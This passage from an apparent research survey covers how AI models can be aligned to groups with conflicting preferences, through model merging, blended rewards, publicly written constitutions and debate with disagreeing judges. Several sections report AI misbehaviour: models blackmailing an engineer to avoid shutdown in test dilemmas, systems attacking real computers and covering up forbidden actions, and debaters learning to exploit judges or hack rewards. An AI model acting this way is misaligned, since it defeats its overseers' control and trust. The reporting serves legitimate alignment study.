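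The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written in the prompt. The merged models won 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 44% when people were, so people preferred the single model. Merging is still clearly practical. However, the experiment never merged two opposed models, because no user wanted an answer that was both short and thorough. It shows that merging can combine one person's compatible preferences, which is much easier than finding a compromise between two people.

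### Blending the rewards instead

A developer can also blend the rewards during training. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation does this without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, apply the derivation of direct preference optimisation to a blended reward, wr<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)r<sub>2</sub>, where w is group 1's weight. They express r<sub>1</sub> in terms of the policy and r<sub>2</sub>, and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry formula for group 1's comparisons. When group 1 prefers y to y′, the loss is

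$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, d - (1-w)\, m}{w}\right)$$

Here d is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of y than that of y′, and m is how much higher group 2's reward model scores y than y′. Suppose group 1 values y 2 points more than y′, group 2 values it 1 point less (m = −1), and the groups count equally. The training target is then λd = 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the policy still moves towards y, but only a quarter as far as it would for group 1 alone.

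Zhou and colleagues prove that this method has the same best policy as RLHF on the blended reward. The guarantee therefore holds when groups disagree with each other, as long as each group's own choices follow Bradley-Terry, but not when people within a group disagree. In their experiments, the method matched or beat RLHF on blended rewards. On a safety task, it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. The researchers used automatic evaluators instead of people, and a developer still has to train a separate model for each balance of rewards.

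Other methods train one model that accepts the weights as an input. The simplest put them in the prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) describes a system called SteerLM, whose users can ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with "helpfulness = 10, verbosity = 1". LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, changes the parameters instead. It adds a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, for each objective and leaves the original model frozen. Training repeats these steps:

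1. Choose a set of weights and mix the adapters in those proportions.
2. Generate eight responses to a prompt and score them on every objective.
3. Combine the scores using the same weights, and update the adapters to favour the responses with the highest totals.

The adapters therefore learn while mixed, unlike models that a developer trains separately and merges later. Using the same weights for the mixture and the scoring matters a lot. On one model, moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points. The change was less than 0.14 when the researchers varied only the mixture or only the scoring during training.

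### Whether merged models match direct training

Karouzos and Aletras also ran one of the best recent tests of merging. They trained five models, each with a different balance between two objectives, then merged the two most extreme models in varying proportions. The table shows the area of the score chart that each method covers. A point is covered if at least one of the method's settings scores at least as well on both objectives, so a larger area is better.

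| Task | Base model | Two models, merged | Five models, trained directly | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | Olmo 3 7B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Correct maths that follows instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
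| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Merging roughly matched direct training in most rows. The comparison slightly favors merging, because 11 merged settings can cover more of the chart than five trained models. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, merging scored clearly lower than direct training for the largest model (0.36 against 0.42).

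LambdaMix did best in every row, but blending explains only part of its lead. For helpful and harmless answers on Qwen3.5-9B, a version trained only at equal weights reached 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the five separate models. LambdaMix has twice as many trainable parameters as each of those models, which may explain some of the difference.

Other tests had mixed results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) merged two code-writing models trained with tests of different strictness and recovered the whole range of trade-offs that had otherwise required a set of training runs. *Bone Soups* (2025) found that with three objectives, direct training did better than merging models each trained on one reward, but merging models each trained on a mixture of rewards did better than both.

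Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested merging on what looks like an easy task. They used multi-objective direct preference optimisation to train models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, then merged models with neighbouring weights to imitate those trained at 0.1, 0.3 and so on. In five of ten comparisons, they detected a difference in scores between the merged model and the directly trained one. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each model was trained only once. Even so, a developer who has promised a group a particular balance should train at that balance, or at least test the merged model against one trained that way.

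### What a weighted sum can't choose

Even perfect blending has a limit, because a weighted sum of rewards can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose two groups value three responses as follows:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C, even though C is the only response that gives both groups something. If C were worth 0.55 to both groups, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55, so a fairly small difference in C's value decides whether any weighting selects the compromise.

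The KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With equal weights, λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, the best policy gives C 23% of the time. At λ = 0.01, that falls to 0.3%.

Whether this is a fault depends on how often the question comes up. Tossing a coin between A and B gives each group 0.5 on average, which is better for both than C. A chatbot that answers thousands of similar questions could reasonably alternate between A and B, but a city has to choose one street plan, so after the toss one group has nothing. MaxMin-RLHF would also rank the coin toss above C, because it compares the groups' average scores.

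A developer who wants C has to combine the two groups' values for each response in some other way before averaging over responses. One way is to score each response by its value to the less satisfied group, which gives C 0.45 and the others 0. Another is to add the square roots of the two values, which gives C about 1.34 and the others 1. Both are choices of the group's scoring rule F and, like MaxMin-RLHF, they need scores that are comparable between groups.

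Rame et al. and Zhou et al. both list this assumption as a limitation. *ParetoHqD* (2025) attributes other methods' poor coverage of the possible trade-offs to weighted sums.

### Groups that want opposite things

Most of these experiments trade one quality of an answer against another, and qualities often go together. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often the response that scored higher on one quality scored lower on another, using a dataset of responses scored by people. This happened in only 2.7% of pairs for helpfulness and correctness, and training improved both at every weight they tried. It happened in 77% of pairs for helpfulness and brevity, and there they found a trade-off. In the original car-free streets example, residents who want broad expansion and residents who want to keep current access disagree about every pair of options.

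Blending helps little in such a case. Suppose the expansion camp values broad expansion, exemptions and current access at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the current-access camp values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, all three options score 0.5, so the best policy is the reference policy, which is the model as it was before anyone was consulted. If the expansion camp's weight rises to 60%, with λ at 0.1 and a reference policy that recommends each option equally often, the model recommends broad expansion 67% of the time, exemptions 24% and current access 9%. At λ = 0.01, it recommends broad expansion almost every time. The weights therefore don't set each camp's share of the answers, and adjusting them isn't a reliable way to find a middle position.

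Rame and colleagues saw something similar with a model that locates objects in pictures. Training it to find small objects made it worse at finding large ones. Averaging the models trained for small, medium and large objects roughly restored the original model's performance, and so did training on the blended reward. In another experiment, adding a reward that conflicted with image quality made merging less effective. Rame and colleagues expect worse results when rewards are "fully antagonist", partly because models trained on opposed rewards are further apart.

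None of these experiments used the preferences of real groups in conflict. The procedures would run on such data, since a reward model of residents' preferences has the same form as one that rewards brevity. But the best theoretical support for merging weakens as the rewards diverge, and there is no direct evidence yet that merging or blending serves opposed groups well.

### Who sets the weights

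In a private conversation, the user can set the weights. This is the most natural use of Personalized Soups and LambdaMix, though Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could turn harmlessness down, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the balance after training is also more transparent, because engineers no longer have to settle it in advance for everybody. This would help a council, which could compare answers from several mixtures before voting on one. But the council would still need a rule for choosing, and the groups could disagree about w as strongly as they did about the streets.

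Some systems let an algorithm set the weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that adjusts them during training according to what the model is still learning. In one experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was harder to learn. This is sensible when the weights apply to qualities of an answer, but if they applied to groups, people would have more or less influence depending on how easily a model learned to please them.

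Technical choices such as rescaling can also change the balance between groups. LambdaMix rescales each objective's scores to have the same spread before weighting them, so that no objective dominates just because its reward model uses bigger numbers. When the objectives represent groups, this also removes differences in how strongly people feel. In the earlier case, 51% of people slightly prefer A, by 0.1, and 49% strongly prefer B, by 0.9. If the groups' weights match their sizes, blending the original scores favours B. After rescaling, both gaps are the same size, so A wins by 51 to 49. Karouzos and Aletras found that rescaling improved coverage for some tasks and models and reduced it for others, so an engineer might well switch it on or off for reasons unrelated to fairness.

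## Whether a group can write the constitution

A written constitution is easier to debate in public than a set of weights for different groups. Residents can read a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", argue about it and vote on it without knowing how training works. Few people could say how a 60% weight for one group would change a chatbot's answers.

Constitutional training also seems to be the main method least affected by whether it serves one person or a group, because its steps are the same no matter who wrote the principles. Leike's plan requires a model that can imitate public deliberation, but a group writing a constitution only has to agree on the wording of its principles.

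### A thousand Americans vote on principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, tried having members of the US public write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

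Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The staff wrote the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

An algorithm then sorted participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups with about 65% and 35% of the voters. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group g that agree with it:

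$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 88% of everyone agrees with it, but it scores only 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though fewer people agree with it overall.

The process, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a kind of majority rule, required more than a majority. A statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. This protects a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a group. If 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.90 and passes easily, even if it affects the objectors most.

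Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The experiment was therefore a fairly easy test of whether a divided group can write a constitution. People may also find it easier to agree that a chatbot should be respectful than to agree on which answers are respectful.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's text focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

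### What the staff decided

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about how many decisions they made between the voting and the training:

| Decision | What the staff did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Cut the submissions to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements | The public could not choose rules that the staff considered out of scope, such as reporting illegal activity |
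| Selection | Ranked statements by group-aware consensus | Broad acceptance counted for more than total support |
| Length | Stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's text | This set the cut-off at 0.723 |
| Repetition | Merged similar statements | Popular ideas got no extra weight |
| Wording | Rewrote statements to begin "Choose the response that" | A flat ban can become a matter of degree |
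| Training prompts | Used the same harmful prompts for both constitutions | Some of the public's principles may seldom have come into play |
| Conflicts | Left them to the model | Nobody voted on which principle should win |

Most of these decisions were reasonable and careful. Several people split and merged statements independently before resolving their differences, and the researchers published the data. But some choices that look like editing can change the balance of the constitution, because training uses one principle at a time.

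Suppose ten principles bear on a choice between two answers, and seven favour answer A. If the AI model draws principles at random, A wins about 70% of the comparisons. Policy training then amplifies that lead, as it does with a majority of people. With λ at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give A about 4,800 times as often as B. Merging four of the seven principles into one would cut A's lead to four against three. Anthropic's text used the word "harmless" six times, while repetitions in the public's text were removed by hand.

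### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the random seed, so this is good evidence that the procedure runs on a group's text without changes.

The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school maths, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's constitution led on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely statistically significant. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a summary for policymakers, calls the models equally harmless, which slightly overstates how harmless the public's model was.

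The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

It also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that declines to give opinions will do badly on a test of whether its opinions resemble theirs. A constitution is better suited to capturing how a group wants an AI system to behave than to capturing the group's own views.

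Some of the behaviour changed as we would expect from the text. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the study did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that how closely such models follow a specific principle was still an open question. The raters also came from a separate recruitment platform, so we don't know whether the people who voted would have preferred the model trained on their principles.

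### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI started with an existing document, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers had about 1,000 people judge responses, then compared their judgments with the Model Spec. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to cover a range of realistic opinions. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same four responses according to the Model Spec.

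People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings might have matched people's fairly often without the text. Repeating the rankings with no document, or with a very different one, would show how far agreement falls. An average can also hide a group that disagrees much more often than everyone else.

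The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted chatbots to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

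OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, says the changes affected the guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as looser rules making mass manipulation easier. This is a sensible reason to reject a popular proposal, but it means the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to participants. It concentrated on preferences that most of them shared and left to later research the disagreements that no single default could resolve.

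### Leaving conflicts to whoever applies the text

A group can agree on every principle in a constitution and still disagree about what a model should do. If a user describes worrying symptoms, one principle may favour an accurate answer and another a reassuring one. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the freedom to decide such cases "alignment discretion". They compare it to the discretion of judges, but point out that nobody reviews an annotator's decisions as a higher court might review a judge's.

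When a constitution's principles are used to compare two responses, there are three possible outcomes. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if they favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. Annotators have to use their own judgment when the principles conflict or are indifferent, but not when they are in consensus.

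Buyl and colleagues applied the 21 starting statements from *Collective Constitutional AI* as principles to two safety datasets, with GPT-4o judging which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. When they agreed, human annotators still chose the response the principles disfavoured 28.9% of the time on Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time on the second dataset. The annotators hadn't been given these principles, so the mismatch doesn't mean they were careless. It suggests that a list of principles many people would accept can be a poor guide to their judgments about particular answers.

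The researchers also worked out which principles took priority when they conflicted. On Anthropic's dataset, human annotators gave high priority to avoiding racism and low priority to protecting free speech. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each ranked 35–37% of pairs of principles differently from the humans, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%. These models are now old, but a group that hands its constitution to an AI model still has this problem, because the model supplies the priorities that the text leaves out. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from this work that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those that annotators enforce.

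The obvious solution is to write clearer rules. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, but more specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that combines background values with explicit rules and gives some instructions priority over others.

Making principles more specific helps only up to a point. Buyl and colleagues warn that it may reduce conflict only by increasing indifference, since a narrow rule applies to fewer cases. Adding rules to fill the gaps then creates new conflicts. The 95 ideas in the public's constitution form 4,465 pairs, far too many to vote on one at a time. A ranking of all 95 would settle every pair, but the slightest gain on a higher principle would then outweigh any loss on a lower one.

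A single author faces these problems too, but can say which principle matters more in a given case. A group may have no consistent answer, because majority votes on which of two principles matters more can form a cycle, just as votes on street plans can. Voters who approve every principle unanimously may still need a voting rule to decide which comes first. Stated priorities narrow an annotator's discretion, but to set them a group has to combine its members' rankings, which is the problem the constitution seemed to avoid.

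### How far training on a constitution generalises

No theorem shows that constitutional training makes a model follow its constitution, so confidence in the method can rest only on its track record. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether training carries over to fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

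Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%.

A dataset of about 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) worked just as well as the roughly 85 million tokens of lookalike dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the test. The researchers split the constitution into sections, had Claude write a scenario for each, and then had Claude rewrite the answers to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

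Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. So the choice of text can make a difference, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a constitution.

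These successes came from tests of a small number of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Lindsey, from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A group can't expect its constitution to govern behaviour more reliably than Anthropic's does.

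A constitution written by the public might govern a model's behaviour less reliably than one written by a company. Kutasov and colleagues used a text that one company wrote. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude in detail, whereas the public's constitution was a list of short instructions that people had voted on, without reasons. If models generalise better when they learn why a rule exists, the public's list lacks explanations that would help them.

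If a group's constitution leaves out the reasons for its rules, they are hard to add afterwards, because people can support the same rule for different reasons. Suppose two residents agree that a chatbot shouldn't recommend a position on car-free streets. One thinks chatbots get too many facts wrong, and the other thinks the decision belongs to residents. If chatbots become more accurate, the first resident may stop supporting the rule, but the second won't. A model that has learned only one of these reasons will apply the rule as only one resident intended.

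### Keeping reasons and dissent in the text

More recent projects try to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how choices alone can mislead. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies. The annotator explained that the shorter reply sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice would naturally infer that the annotator likes detail.

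The method builds a constitution from annotators' explanations of why they preferred particular responses and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. The general statements matter because ordinary comparisons of responses rarely bring up dangers that current models already avoid. A language model turns both sources into candidate principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group. For the general statements, the grouping method is designed to give each body of opinion its fair share of the principles.

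People preferred the result to a constitution inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks, although the model trained on the new one put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. Bell and colleagues didn't compare their constitution with a company's. Summarising a group's most typical statements is also likely to lose the unusual ones, and AI-written consensus statements could have the same problem.

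Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, would keep unusual views in the constitution. They propose that a country such as Denmark write a constitution for its own AI models and revise it regularly, marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and divide social groups rather than a few individuals. The same people must draft every version so that the minority versions aren't badly written.

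This would preserve much of what the vote in *Collective Constitutional AI* left out, and it would show whether the same group kept losing. But a model still has to answer the user. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present several positions, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a person, and they leave that choice to the people who train and deploy it. Those people would then have much of the discretion that Buyl and colleagues worry about, though they would know where the disagreements were.

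Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the committee that decided on changes. The result offers little evidence about how to choose such a committee, and the researchers have yet to train a model on a text with contested provisions.

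## Whether debate and other oversight methods need a single judge

A constitution with contested provisions leaves some decisions to whoever applies it, and that person may not be able to tell whether an AI's answer is good. Debate is meant to help by having a rival AI look for faults in the answer. Someone still has to judge the debate, and the theory behind it assumes a single judge.

### The game and its judge

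In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two debaters may give the same answer, and the judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater who lies gives its rival an easy way to win. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that in every equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

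Short debates can settle large questions because the debaters argue only about the part they disagree on. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the other thinks that count is wrong. The first has to give a count for each half of the range, and the second picks the half it disputes. After about 40 halvings, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

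The holiday example works the same way if the judge can rank any two destinations. But someone who loves beaches and someone who loves glaciers would rank destinations differently, so debate would find a different best destination for each. Later theory has mostly dealt with questions that have one right answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines a debate's error as the gap between its outcome and the true answer. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the aim as guaranteeing that human judgments are correct.

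That aim makes sense for prime numbers, and also for whether closing a street would reduce pollution outside a school. Judges may disagree about the pollution at first, but they would probably agree if they understood all the evidence. Two judges who accept all the same facts could still disagree about whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys for people who can't walk far, because that is a question of value. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check. Irving and colleagues also wanted experiments on moral questions, but they were mainly worried about biased judges, and asked whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral views they already held. That question still assumes there is a better view on which the judges could converge.

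### When the judges want different things

Suppose that 60% of judges want to expand the city's car-free streets, 40% want to keep current access, and no argument would change anyone's mind. A judge drawn at random decides each debate. These are one debater's chances of winning:

| Its answer | Rival argues for expansion | Rival argues for current access |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 50% | 60% |
| Current access | 40% | 50% |

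Each debater does better by arguing for expansion, whatever the other does, so both will learn to do it. They then compete on the reasons they give, and a reason that appeals to the 60% wins more often than an equally true one that appeals to the 40%. The debate can therefore leave out everything the minority cares about, even when honesty is the winning strategy.

Debate before a random judge is the same game as Nash learning, in which two policies compete to give the response people prefer, except that the debaters also make arguments. It therefore works as a voting rule that favours whatever a majority wants. If the debaters know who the judge is before they answer, they will argue for whatever that judge wants. A developer could then ask the trained model to answer for a particular kind of judge, which is close to steerable pluralism.

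Disagreement also undermines the argument that debates can be short. Suppose a street plan removes parking, fells some trees and raises taxes. A third of the judges would reject the plan over the parking, another third over the trees and the rest over the taxes, but each accepts it unless somebody mentions the feature they dislike. If the opponent has room for one objection and doesn't know who the judge is, the plan wins two-thirds of the time, even though every judge would reject it if fully informed. Let H<sub>i</sub>(x, y) be 1 if judge i accepts plan x after hearing objection y, and 0 otherwise. In general,

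$$\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_i\big[H_i(x,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[\min_y H_i(x,y)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the plan's chance of surviving the best single objection, which is 2/3 here. The right-hand side is its chance if the opponent can tailor the objection to the judge, which is zero. With one known judge the two values are always equal, so the problem arises only with groups. A developer could fix the problem by telling the opponent who the judge is or by allowing longer replies, but groups with more separate concerns need more debate.

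Human judges are also expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts. If the developer pools verdicts from judges with different values, that model will have the same problems as any other reward model trained on pooled comparisons.

### What the experiments tested

Researchers have tested debate almost entirely on questions with an answer key, because otherwise they can't easily measure whether the judge was right.

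In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, covering subjects such as reading comprehension, maths and science. AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time. They were also more accurate after a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had read an article that the judges hadn't seen, but on the other questions this comparison gave mixed results.

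Kenton and colleagues only prompted models to debate and didn't train them to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites two later studies, both from 2026, that did. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking. In the other, it improved accuracy in maths but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate could help a weak AI judge give a stronger model more accurate rewards. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's decisions were checked against test cases and hidden solutions, and its score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three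 of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing. The researchers measured how accurate the rewards were but didn't train a model on them. Their conditions for success are also hard to apply to values, since it isn't clear what would make a critic better than a judge at deciding how much parking matters.

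Two months later, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI consultants cooperate instead of compete. The consultants looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. The researchers took ideas from human mediation, but the disagreement was between AIs, whereas in AI mediation a model helps people find common ground. The questions were expert-level multiple choice, and the researchers kept only those on which exactly one consultant was right at the start.

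Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. One of the two consultants was right on each question, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. A judge who always trusted the consultant with the better record on each set of questions would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than with the new method, although a real judge might not know which consultant that was.

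The consultants ended up agreeing on at least 96% of questions, and in the runs the researchers checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both consultants settle on a wrong answer, and they could identify these cases using the answer key. Questions of value have no answer key, and a judge who almost always accepts what two models have agreed adds very little of anyone's values to the result.

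Other experiments varied what the judges believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge claims that experts had checked. Debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71% in the mainstream group and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. It is encouraging that people who started with different beliefs moved towards the same answers, but this is expected on factual questions, where the evidence gives both groups a reason to converge.

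*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested panels of judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Majority votes by small groups were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 46% and 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

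Judges on AI panels tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell. On a question of value, the same tendency could remove a minority's view, and researchers would have no error to measure.

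Even on factual questions, judges don't apply a completely settled standard. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading first impression, which shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had selected tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Because the researchers knew the culprit, they could separate persuasion from accuracy. If a debater persuaded a judge to care less about disabled residents, it would be much harder to say whether the judge had been manipulated or had learned something.

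| Study | Questions | Source of the right answers | Main difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reading, maths, science and others | Existing datasets | Ability |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and visual puzzles | Test cases and hidden solutions | Ability |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert multiple choice | Existing datasets | Ability |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | Expert fact-checks | Factual beliefs |
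| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Science and technology | The researchers | Factual beliefs |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | The story's solution | None by design |

None of these experiments varied the judges' values. The closest seems to be a 2025 study that used subjective questions, but its main finding was that debaters argued more persuasively for what they already believed. The experiments show that debate can be run with many different judges and sometimes helps them find the truth, but they offer almost no evidence about whether it serves a group whose members want different things.

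Researchers could test directly whether debate needs a single judge by recruiting judges who agree on the facts but disagree about, for example, whether privacy matters more than safety. They could train debaters with judges from each camp separately and with a mixture of the two, then ask members of the smaller camp how much worse the mixed version's answers were for them than answers from the version trained with their camp alone.

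### Changing the standard, the panel or the question

A developer could ask the judge to apply a stated standard. The debate would then be about which street plan best fits the council's policy, such as cutting pollution as much as possible without adding more than ten minutes to any disabled resident's journey. Judges who dislike the policy can still agree on what follows from it, so the debate again has a right answer. This works less well if the standard is vague. Even principles that most people accept can conflict, as Buyl and colleagues found, and two judges could resolve those conflicts differently. The developer could also run a separate debate for each camp. For example, one debate could be about which plan best serves residents who put access first, and the developer could then check the answer with some of those residents.

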